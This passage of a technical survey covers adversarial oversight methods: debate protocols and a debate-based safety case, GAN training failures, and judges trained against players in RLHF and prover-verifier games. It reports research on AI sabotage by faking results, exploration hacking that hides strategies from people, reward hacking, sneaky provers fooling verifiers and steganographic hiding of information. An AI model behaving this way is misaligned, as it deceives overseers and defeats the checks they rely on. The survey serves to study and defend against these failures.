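*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems more simply. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her, and a majority would settle the question. If she is wrong about the majority, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting her. These make up at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour, so checking one of those at random has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false subclaim.

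Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 papers at each of three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. If ρ is 4, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 debates have about a 99 percent chance. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Honesty is also each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other player does, whereas the earlier result holds only on average.

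This protocol still rejects correct arguments that are too sensitive. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses the judge only by asking it questions needs at least on the order of ρ^d of them. Avoiding this limit would require knowing something about how the judge reaches its verdicts, which is hard to imagine with a human judge.

### From proofs to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case requires showing that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that the agent is rarely wrong at such an equilibrium, that further training during use keeps its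 errors rare, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

The first of these claims depends entirely on training, because a proof that a good equilibrium exists doesn't show that gradient descent will reach it. *AI safety via debate* describes a training failure in which both players become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one of them starts lying again. Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that training would reward, such as a counterargument it is hiding from people. They have no reliable way to rule this out, which they call a major gap.

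Buhl and colleagues use prover-estimator debate to support the claim that the agent is rarely wrong at equilibrium. They compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that follows every branch of the argument and has the judge assess every endpoint. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, which is why obfuscation matters. The procedure's answers must also be true, which requires a judge without serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but a consistent bias would keep reinforcing the same wrong answers. That bias could come from the human judges or from the model that replaces them for most of training. The answers must also remain true when the probabilities change slightly, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of this blank.

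Keeping the agent honest during use relies on the same game and judge, so it has both problems. The claim about tolerating errors depends on the game and judge only because they affect the error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that serious sabotage would take many errors in a row. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that players can answer honestly and still reveal information they shouldn't.

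### When the judge is wrong

The proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues treat the judge as an oracle that answers any small question. The correct answer to the main question is then whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If a judge wrongly believes that small studies are as reliable as large ones, the "honest" strategy in these proofs is to argue from that belief. Neither player can exploit the judge in such a model, because the judge's verdict on a small claim is true by definition.

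Even rare mistakes by the judge could undo the guarantee. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true claims at the bottom in the example with 300 debates, an honest Alice would have about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one debate. A rule that treats a single loss as proof of lying would then reject almost every correct answer. (This calculation is original.) Designers could compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1 percent of the debates, and a liar would lose at least 2.5 percent if the judge caught every false claim it saw. But designers would need to know the judge's error rate, and a liar who found false claims that the judge accepts could build her argument on them and lose less often.

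Competitive debate looks less reliable in theory that assumes a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a proof that weak judges can't reliably settle complex adversarial disputes, and that they do better when the two models work together to resolve their disagreement or find the exact point that causes it. The proof assumes a particular gap in ability between the models and the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage, notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

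Belief bias also appears in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. Researchers also instructed an older language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either accurate or false general beliefs about each topic. After it read a debate, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with accurate beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 percent with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent when given false beliefs, so the effect depends on the judge.

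The 2018 proposal suggested a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for bias. In the same experiments, voting among human judges after a debate raised accuracy from 43 to 62.5 percent. Discussion among model judges was riskier. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1 percent for correct answers and 27.8 percent for wrong ones, and discussion made the panels more accurate.

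## Generative adversarial networks, where the opponent is also the referee

The debate proofs assume a judge that is right by definition. A GAN's discriminator starts by classifying samples at random and learns to tell real from generated ones while the generator trains against it. Its training labels are always correct, an advantage that the judges in debate and red teaming lack. But a label records only whether a sample came from the data or the generator, while designers want samples that look real and are as varied as the data.

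The generator's task is to fool the discriminator, so doing so counts as exploiting the referee only if the generator wins without bringing its samples closer to the data. The discriminator can also win for the wrong reasons, by separating real from generated samples using differences that have little to do with realism.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game. Let G(z) be the sample that the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) the discriminator's probability that x is real. The objective is

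V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

The discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it.

Now hold the generator fixed. Write p(x) for how common a sample is in the data and q(x) for how common it is in the generator's output. At each x, the discriminator's choice of D contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

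D*(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

If a kind of picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, this optimal discriminator rates it 0.75, and the generator gains by making more pictures of that kind. The rating is 0.25 if the kind is three times as common in the generator's output as in the data.

Substituting D* into the objective gives V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If m is the average of p and q, JSD is half the average of log(p/m) over real samples plus half the average of log(q/m) over generated ones. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and reaches its maximum of log 2 when they don't overlap. V therefore ranges from about −1.39 for a perfect generator to 0 for one whose distribution doesn't overlap with the data's.

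The generator can't exploit this discriminator, because it can lower V only by bringing q closer to p. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely in small steps. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover real training, which changes a network's weights instead of changing the distribution directly.

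### Why the generator's gradient vanishes

The theory suggests training the discriminator until it stops improving, updating the generator once, and repeating. In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better, for reasons Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288. Real photographs also seem to fill only a thin part of that space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, just as two curves drawn at random on a page may cross but are unlikely to run along each other. A perfect discriminator can then rate nearly all real photographs 1 and nearly all fakes 0. Its ratings can also be flat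 around both surfaces, so that a small change to a fake picture leaves its rating at 0. The divergence stays at log 2 however close the surfaces are, so it doesn't measure the generator's progress.

Networks learn by following a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 − D(G(z))) for the generator's weights is

−(slope of D at the fake sample) × (effect of the weights on the sample) / (1 − D)

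The perfect discriminator has a value and slope of 0 on fake samples. If the actual discriminator's value and slope differ from these by less than ε in total, the slope is less than ε and the denominator is more than 1 − ε. If the typical effect of the weights is at most M, the size of the average gradient is less than Mε/(1 − ε). With M = 1, this bound is 0.11 when ε is 0.1 and 0.001 when ε is 0.001.

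Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on an early image GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Its error fell to almost nothing even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose pictures looked remarkably good. The generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps. The generator is then in much the same position as a proposer that loses whether it is right or wrong, even though this referee makes no mistakes.

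The usual fix, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, has the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. The discriminator computes D by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The original loss changes with that score at a rate of D, and the new one at a rate of 1 − D. For a fake that the discriminator rates 0.001, the rate rises from 0.001 to 0.999, so the generator now gets its strongest signal when the discriminator is most confident in rejecting its fakes.

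Arjovsky and Bottou objected that this replaces vanishing updates with unstable ones. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, the new update divides a small error in the discriminator's slope by a small error in its value, and the result can be huge. If these errors were independent random noise, the updates would have infinite variance. They conceded that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the pictures worse.

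### How the discriminator wins without judging realism

Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that fully training the discriminator on a finite data set would lead to overfitting, meaning that it would fit the particular training examples instead of what they have in common. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) showed that this can happen even when the generator already matches the data exactly. Two random samples from a continuous distribution will almost certainly have no picture in common, so the discriminator can classify every training example correctly by memorising which are real and which are generated. Its ratings then carry no information about how close the two distributions are. Adding training examples did not fix this in a test with two simple bell-shaped distributions.

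Memorising also distorts what the generator learns. Suppose the discriminator rates a real picture 0.5 higher than a fake one. If the two pictures are 0.01 apart, the average slope of its rating between them is 50, and if they are 0.0001 apart, it is 5,000. Training averages the gradients from a batch of fakes, so one extreme slope can outweigh all the others and pull many fakes towards the same real picture. *Alleviation of Gradient Exploding in GANs* (Tao and Wang, 2019) described this as a vicious circle, because the fakes that gather around that picture make the problem there worse.

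In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) observed the process in StyleGAN2, a leading image generator at the time. They trained it on subsets of a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators. Every run began in the same way, with the FID falling, but it eventually began to rise, and did so sooner with fewer photographs. Meanwhile, the discriminator rated its training photographs ever higher and the fakes ever lower. It also began to rate real photographs that it hadn't trained on more like the fakes. It made these false rejections without any player tricking it into them.

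In the same runs, the discriminator came to rely on only a handful of features. The memorising discriminator easily beats the current generator, but the generator could satisfy this referee with pictures that have those features and are otherwise nonsense.

An incidental cue can have the same effect without memorising. In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, the new discriminator separated good-looking fakes from real pictures almost at once. It was probably using small traces that a person would not notice or care about, and removing them would not necessarily make the pictures look better.

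The discriminator's input also matters. In *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction*, Raheja and Alikaniotis (2020) trained a generator to correct sentences. One kind of discriminator received only the corrected sentence, and another received the original as well. The first could not detect whether a fluent sentence corrected the original or said something else, so a generator that always produced the same grammatical sentence would have earned a high reward. On one test set, training with the first kind lowered a standard accuracy score from 47.3 to 43.5, while training with the second raised it to 50.0.

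### How the generator wins without matching the data

A mode is a cluster of similar samples, such as all pictures of the digit 7. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the data's modes, perhaps very realistically. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could cause it. A discriminator that rates one picture at a time can penalize the lack of variety only indirectly, by lowering its rating of whatever the generator makes too often. The generator may then collapse onto another mode.

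Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial traced mode collapse to the order of moves. In the theory, the discriminator responds to the generator, and the generator does best by matching the data. If the generator instead responds to a fixed discriminator, it does best by turning every input z into the one picture the discriminator rates highest. Updating both networks at once favours neither order, but in practice it often behaves like the second.

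A game with two numbers shows why the cycle need not end. One player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients continuously, x changes at a rate of −y and y at a rate of x. This keeps x² + y² constant, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. If they instead update at the same time in steps of size h, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + h² with each step, and they spiral outwards. A referee that keeps learning may make each exploit temporary, but new ones can keep appearing for as long as training lasts.

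Researchers disagreed about how much of mode collapse the loss explains. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that with an optimal discriminator, the −log D update follows the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q). KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over generated samples, which penalizes unrealistic samples heavily and missing modes very little. The negative JSD term also pushes the distributions apart. But Goodfellow had pointed out that GANs still collapsed when trained on approximations of KL(p‖q), which penalizes missing modes heavily, and blamed the training procedure instead. His argument seems better, since changing the loss didn't prevent the collapse.

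An early remedy for the lack of variety was minibatch features, which let the discriminator compare each sample with others in its batch and so detect fakes that are unusually similar. Unrolled GANs, another early remedy, addressed the order of moves by predicting how the discriminator would change over its next few updates and accounting for those changes when updating the generator. Fully training the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, but looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced collapse.

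In a stranger case, two generators in effect cooperated. CycleGAN learned to convert pictures between two styles without matched examples. One generator, F, turned aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two discriminators checked whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. A further loss, called cycle consistency, measured how much a photograph changed when F turned it into a map and G turned it back. The designers hoped a low loss would mean that the map showed what was in the photograph.

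Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that G restored details missing from the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey. F had hidden the information in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Random noise of about 1 percent of the brightness range ruined the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression. Smoother noise, which varied less from pixel to pixel, did little harm, so G was relying mainly on the hidden signal rather than the visible map.

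The generators couldn't reconstruct photographs perfectly without hiding information in the maps, because many photographs correspond to the same map and a plain map can't record the colour of every roof. The cycle loss still required perfect reconstruction, and as a fixed formula it couldn't adapt when the generators satisfied it by hiding information. Real maps don't contain the hidden signal, so the discriminator for maps could in principle have learned to reject maps that did, but it evidently didn't do so well enough. G made the trick easier during training, as the change to a map needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank. Chu and colleagues suggested giving maps an extra channel for the missing information, to reduce F's incentive to hide it in the picture.

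"Discriminator collapse" is a looser term than mode collapse and can describe two opposite outcomes. In one, the discriminator wins by separating real from fake perfectly, so its loss falls to zero and the generator gets little useful feedback. In the other, the discriminator ignores most of what makes a picture realistic, and the generator can benefit. The face experiments showed that both can happen together, so a discriminator's loss alone can't show which network has the advantage.

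### Limiting how fast each network learns

One simple way to restrain a network is to train it less. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k updates of the discriminator with one of the generator, and used k = 1 because it took the least computation. A larger k should bring the discriminator closer to its optimum, but Goodfellow reported in 2016 that this usually brought no clear improvement. Thanh-Tung and colleagues later argued that a fixed number of updates at a shared learning rate stops the discriminator from staying at its memorising optimum as the fakes approach the real data. They proved this only for a linear discriminator. On this account, limiting the discriminator's updates makes it somewhat less accurate but reduces overfitting.

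Another option is to give each network its own learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proved that this can bring both networks to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither can reduce its own loss with a small change. The proof assumes, among other things, that the discriminator would converge to a minimum of its loss if the generator were held fixed. The generator must change slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up, which is the opposite of the conditions for the Helvetica scenario.

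But a discriminator that keeps up with the generator helps only if it is learning the right thing. Thanh-Tung and colleagues pointed out that the ratio of the two learning rates grows without limit in the theory, so a discriminator with finite data might stay throughout training at an optimum where it has memorised that data. In their small experiment, extreme slopes persisted with separate learning rates but came and went with equal ones. A proof that training converges to a local equilibrium does not show that the generator matches the data there.

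Raheja and Alikaniotis tested how accurate the discriminator should be before adversarial training begins. They pretrained the generator until it stopped improving, pretrained seven discriminators to different accuracies between 60 and 90 percent, and then trained the generator with each one. Discriminators pretrained to 70 to 75 percent worked best. Those that began at 60 or 65 percent gave poor guidance, and those that began at 85 or 90 percent penalised the generator so heavily that its performance got steadily worse.

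### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Another approach limits how sharply the discriminator's ratings can change between similar pictures, without changing its training time. Arjovsky and Bottou first suggested adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out the two thin surfaces so that they overlap. They warned that the generator's samples need the same noise when the generator is being updated. Otherwise, errors exactly on the generator's surface barely affect the discriminator's loss. The generator trains only on that surface, so it can lower its own loss by producing meaningless samples there.

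They also recommended measuring the gap between distributions with the Wasserstein distance. If the distributions are piles of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. Suppose all the real samples lie on one line and all the fakes on a parallel line at a distance d. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for any d above zero, but the Wasserstein distance is d, so it falls steadily as the generator improves.

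In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives each sample a score with no upper or lower limit instead of a probability. It is trained to make the average score of real samples exceed that of fakes by as much as possible, but the slope of its scores may not exceed 1. A real and a fake picture that are 0.01 apart can then differ in score by at most 0.01, so even a perfect discriminator's scores change gradually between them instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. Later methods limited the slope in different places.

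| Method | Where it acts | Slope it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein gradient penalty | Random points between real and fake samples | 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | Everywhere, through the weights | At most 1 |
| R1 penalty | Real samples | 0 |
| R2 penalty | Fake samples | 0 |
| Penalty of Thanh-Tung and colleagues | Paths from fake to real samples | 0 |

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss when the discriminator's slope differs from its target. In the Wasserstein version, this term is λ times the average of (slope − 1)², where λ sets the penalty's strength. Spectral normalisation instead divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. No layer can then increase the difference between two pictures, and neither can the whole network if its other operations don't. This method needs no sample points, but it limits the discriminator's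 slope even where a steep one would be useful.

The R1 penalty is γ/2 times the average squared slope on real samples, where γ sets the strength. It pushes the slope toward zero because a generator that already matches the data should receive no push. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain that the Wasserstein penalty fails to converge because it still encourages a slope after the generator matches the data. Earlier work had proved that training with R1 converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium.

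Early in training, the networks are usually far from equilibrium. Huang and colleagues tested several losses on images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 modes. With R1 alone, training soon broke down as the discriminator's slope on fakes exploded. A powerful discriminator can be flat around real samples and still be steep around fake ones. Adding R2, the same penalty on fakes, made training stable, but the generator trained with the ordinary GAN loss still produced only 693 of the 1,000 modes.

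They recovered all 1,000 by also changing what the discriminator compares. The ordinary loss trains it only to separate all real samples from all fakes, so the generator can push its fakes just past a single boundary and stop. A relativistic loss scores each fake against a real sample, which in effect puts a boundary near every real sample. This directly restrains the generator's shortcut, while R1 and R2 keep the discriminator stable enough for the comparison to work. R1 alone is sometimes enough, though. The StyleGAN series used it successfully, as did a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that Huang and colleagues trained.

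### Stopping the discriminator from memorising

One-sided label smoothing is meant to reduce the discriminator's overconfidence. It sets the training target for real samples to 0.9 instead of 1, which lowers the optimal rating to 0.9p/(p + q). Goodfellow warned against also raising the target for fakes from 0 to, for example, 0.1. The optimal rating would then be (0.9p + 0.1q)/(p + q), which stays near 0.1 where the generator makes many samples and the data contain almost none, so the discriminator would reinforce the generator's mistakes.

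Tao and Wang went further and labelled some fakes as real, choosing those with the lowest ratings because these probably lay where too many fakes had gathered. On a test distribution with eight clusters, their generator at first covered three and later spread to the others. *Deceive D* (2021) also presented fakes as real, but adjusted how often according to how badly the discriminator was overfitting. Both methods deliberately gave up correct labels, a GAN's main advantage, because a label that correctly identifies a sample's source can still be a poor guide to its realism.

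Karras and colleagues instead changed the pictures, using a method called adaptive discriminator augmentation. It applied random shifts, rotations, colour changes and similar alterations, each with probability p, to every picture the discriminator received, real or fake. This made individual photographs harder to memorise. The method applied the same alterations when the generator was learning, so the generator had to produce pictures that would match the data after alteration.

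The alterations can leak into the generator's output. If the program always turns each picture by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator has no way to distinguish which way up the originals were, and the generator may make its faces sideways. If the program skips the rotation often enough, upright faces are the most common among the real pictures, and the generator has to match that too. In tests the faces came out upright as long as p, the probability of applying the rotation, stayed below about 0.85.

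To set p automatically, Karras and colleagues needed a measure of overfitting. One candidate was

r_v = (average score on training pictures − average score on held-out pictures) / (average score on training pictures − average score on fakes)

Suppose the average raw scores are 2 for training pictures, −1 for held-out real pictures and −2 for fakes. Then r_v is 3/4, where 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting. The discriminator is scoring held-out real pictures almost as low as fakes. The drawback is that calculating r_v requires holding back pictures from training when they are already scarce.

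Their preferred measure, r_t, needs only the training pictures. It is the average of +1 for each picture the discriminator scores as positive, meaning real, and −1 for each it scores as negative. They aimed for 0.6, which means that 80 percent of training pictures have positive scores. Every four batches, the program raised p if r_t was too high and lowered it if too low.

With this control, overfitting stopped at every training set size tested, and a few thousand pictures were often enough to match StyleGAN2's results with ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the best FID on record fell from 5.59 to 2.42. With only 2,000 faces, however, p rose past the safe level, and quality began to fall once p passed about 0.5. In tests of fixed augmentation on 140,000 pictures, half of them mirror images, every type of alteration made the results worse.

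### Should the two networks be equally strong?

Many practitioners took such failures to mean that neither network should overpower the other. Goodfellow doubted this in 2016, writing that nobody had compellingly shown that such balance was desirable or feasible. A GAN works because the discriminator estimates the ratio of p to q, and the estimate is correct only when the discriminator is optimal, so a dominant discriminator is fine in principle. If the generator's gradient vanishes, designers should change the loss, and if it grows too large, they should smooth the labels.

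The weak point is the step from an optimal discriminator to a dominant one. They are the same with unlimited data, but Thanh-Tung and colleagues showed that with a finite data set, the discriminator that wins most completely has memorised the examples and doesn't estimate the ratio at all. The face experiments support this result. As the discriminator grew more confident, it became less accurate on held-out pictures, and then the fakes got worse.

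The grammar study is a poor test of Goodfellow's claim, although it seems to support balance because both weak and strong discriminators did badly. A generator that writes words can't receive a gradient through the discriminator, so Raheja and Alikaniotis used reinforcement learning with a reward of −log(1 − D). For outputs that the discriminator rates 0.01 and 0.001, the rewards are about 0.010 and 0.001, a small difference for the generator to learn from. A reward that separated poor outputs more clearly might have made a strong discriminator useful. The study also varied only the discriminator's starting accuracy, and both networks kept learning after that.

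Making the discriminator weak also causes a problem, because the generator can then exploit the referee. Thanh-Tung and colleagues cite a proof that a generator can beat a discriminator of limited capacity by reproducing a limited number of training examples, since such a discriminator can't detect the lack of variety.

*Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models* (Bond and Doğan, 2024) offers some support for strong discriminators. It analyses very simple GANs in which the generator learns a set of features that make up the data. The generator learned these features one after another when the discriminator could handle only one at a time, and all together when the discriminator had as many features as the generator. Learning them together was faster and gave better results. On handwritten digits with 36 features, the generator learned all of them in one pass through the data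 with the stronger discriminator, while half were still noise after five passes with the weaker one. However, the learning rates needed careful tuning, and the stronger discriminator only matched the generator in strength.

These results suggest that a capable discriminator with limits on its slope and its ability to memorise works better than one that is simply weak. Goodfellow was right that designers shouldn't treat equality between the two networks as a goal in itself, but too optimistic that a better loss and smoother labels would be enough. The two networks in Huang and colleagues' main image experiments have about 25 million parameters each, but their equal size doesn't explain their stability. In the digit test, with the networks unchanged, training failed or succeeded depending on whether the penalty covered fakes as well as real samples.

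### GANs since 2025

By 2025, diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, had replaced GANs as the usual way to generate images. Huang and colleagues argue that GANs fell behind partly because fear of instability kept researchers using old network designs and poorly understood tricks. Their model, R3GAN, combines the relativistic loss with R1 and R2 and drops the tricks. On the face photographs it reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 with similar-sized networks, and it compared well with diffusion models on several data sets.

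The new loss directly accounts for little of that gain. In shorter runs, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its tricks raised this to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making those designs usable. Other researchers have since adopted the model for work with little data. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate pictures of embryos.

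Adversarial training is also still used late in the training of image and video models that first learn by diffusion. The discriminator compares their output with real examples, which helps a slow model learn to produce a sharp picture or clip in one or a few steps. These generators start out close to the data, where, by Thanh-Tung and colleagues' argument, a memorising discriminator should differ most from the ideal one. They probably need limits on the discriminator's slope at least as much as a GAN trained from scratch does, and the language and music models that learn from a discriminator's reward may too.

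## Judges that are trained along with the player

A GAN's labels record only where a sample came from, so a judge of essays or proofs needs labels from another source. In the usual training loop, the player finds outputs that the judge overrates, a person or program labels them as bad, and the judge trains on those labels before the player continues.

Most of these judges are reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A language model, the player, then trains to get high scores from the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a fixed reward model can fail because training changes the player's responses, which may then differ from the collection the reward model learned from.

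Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, alternated between retraining the reward model and the player for four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, the player had 410 million parameters, and the retrained reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the large model compared pairs of the player's responses to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model was trained on those comparisons, and the player was trained against the new reward model. Exploitation tended to decrease from round to round, but the improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after four in every design tested.

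Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than discarding some or all of the older comparisons. Restarting the player from its original weights each round also helped. Players that kept some of their earlier training often failed to recover from exploits they had learned early on.

### Using a second reward model to label exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for exploits deliberately and label them without human help. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. The attacker's reward is

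R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other one, and λ is usually above 1. If R₁ is no higher than the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker receives a penalty instead. The program keeps the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pairs each with an ordinary response, and labels the ordinary one as better. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

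The attacker fooled three leading reward models more than 80 percent of the time, for example with responses that lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle. After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Players could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The second reward model is the only check on the first, and it is a limited one. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and a much larger model's scores. It was near zero for ordinary responses (−0.05) but strong for the attacker's (−0.70). Disagreement therefore identifies strange responses well, but it can't reveal a mistake that both reward models make. The attack's failure after two rounds may mean only that the attacker had run out of responses on which the two models disagreed.

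### Provers that try to fool a verifier

An answer key is a better source of labels where one exists. Researchers can use it to train a verifier against an untrusted prover, as in the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convince it. A program labels each solution correct or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key.

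In each round, a new verifier trains on an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions from all earlier provers. A new prover then trains against that verifier, typically until the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's correct ones. Reaching that point took more training steps each round. The two roles share weights, which might have slowed the sneaky one, so the researchers also trained separate sneaky provers. After the initial round, none of these could exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth round.

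Success depended on how the prover was rewarded. The version that worked best subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. Solutions below the average received −1. Solutions above it received their adjusted score if the answer suited the role and the negative of that score if not, so the prover learned mainly to be convincing. Another version gave a fixed penalty to every answer that didn't suit the role, which put correctness first for the helpful role and incorrectness first for the sneaky one. Under this reward, sneaky provers did not consistently need longer to win. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could separate correct from wrong solutions by style and learned little about the mathematics.

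The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check, as contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. However, the prover was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having another model solve the problem. A faithful translator turns that model's solution into a proof the verifier can check. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. This method still takes its labels from an answer key.

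Other systems update the player and the judge together. *Cooper* (2025) updates both in a single training step and gives its reward model a reference answer to compare with each response. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier on whether the final answers are right. Early on, the solver is usually wrong, so most of the verifier's labels are "incorrect", and this imbalance can make the verifier's training collapse.

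Correct labels don't prevent every failure. In *V1* (2026), one model both writes solutions and scores them, and tests determine which solutions are right. The model is rewarded for correct solutions and for accurate scores. If it practises scoring pairs in which both solutions are wrong, it can learn to stop solving problems and write empty solutions, which are easy to reject correctly. It could also take a shortcut by giving every solution a score near the middle of the scale. To prevent this, a score earns no reward unless it is within 0.2 of the true value, which is 0 for a wrong solution and 1 for a correct one.

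### An auditor for a frozen reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi and colleagues describe an auditor that learns by competing with a language model called the hacker. In this first stage of training, the hacker earns reward for high scores from the reward model and for responses that the auditor rates as genuine. The auditor trains on the hacker's latest responses and on older ones that the auditor still fails to catch. It reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which that model computes its score.

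The auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high score alone doesn't identify one, because some of the hacker's responses may really be good. The program therefore compares each response with a pair from the original human preference data, where people chose one response and rejected the other. It calculates

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the hacker's score minus the chosen response's score, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. C compares the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one in activation space with the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the hacker's 3, so that G is 1. If C is 0.9, S is 0.1, and the response has probably improved in the way people wanted. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8, which suggests the response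 got its high score in some other way, and the program is more likely to use it as an example of an exploit.

Nobody inspects the hacker's responses, so the external ground truth comes from the earlier human choices. The researchers also check the chosen responses against measures of the task. They acknowledge that the method can miss an exploit that resembles what people preferred, and that it can't correct errors in the preferences. In the three tasks they tested, however, the formula worked as well as labels verified by task-specific measures. The auditor's AUC, the chance that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, was 0.82 with the formula, 0.80 with the verified labels, and 0.74 when the program treated everything the hacker wrote as an exploit.

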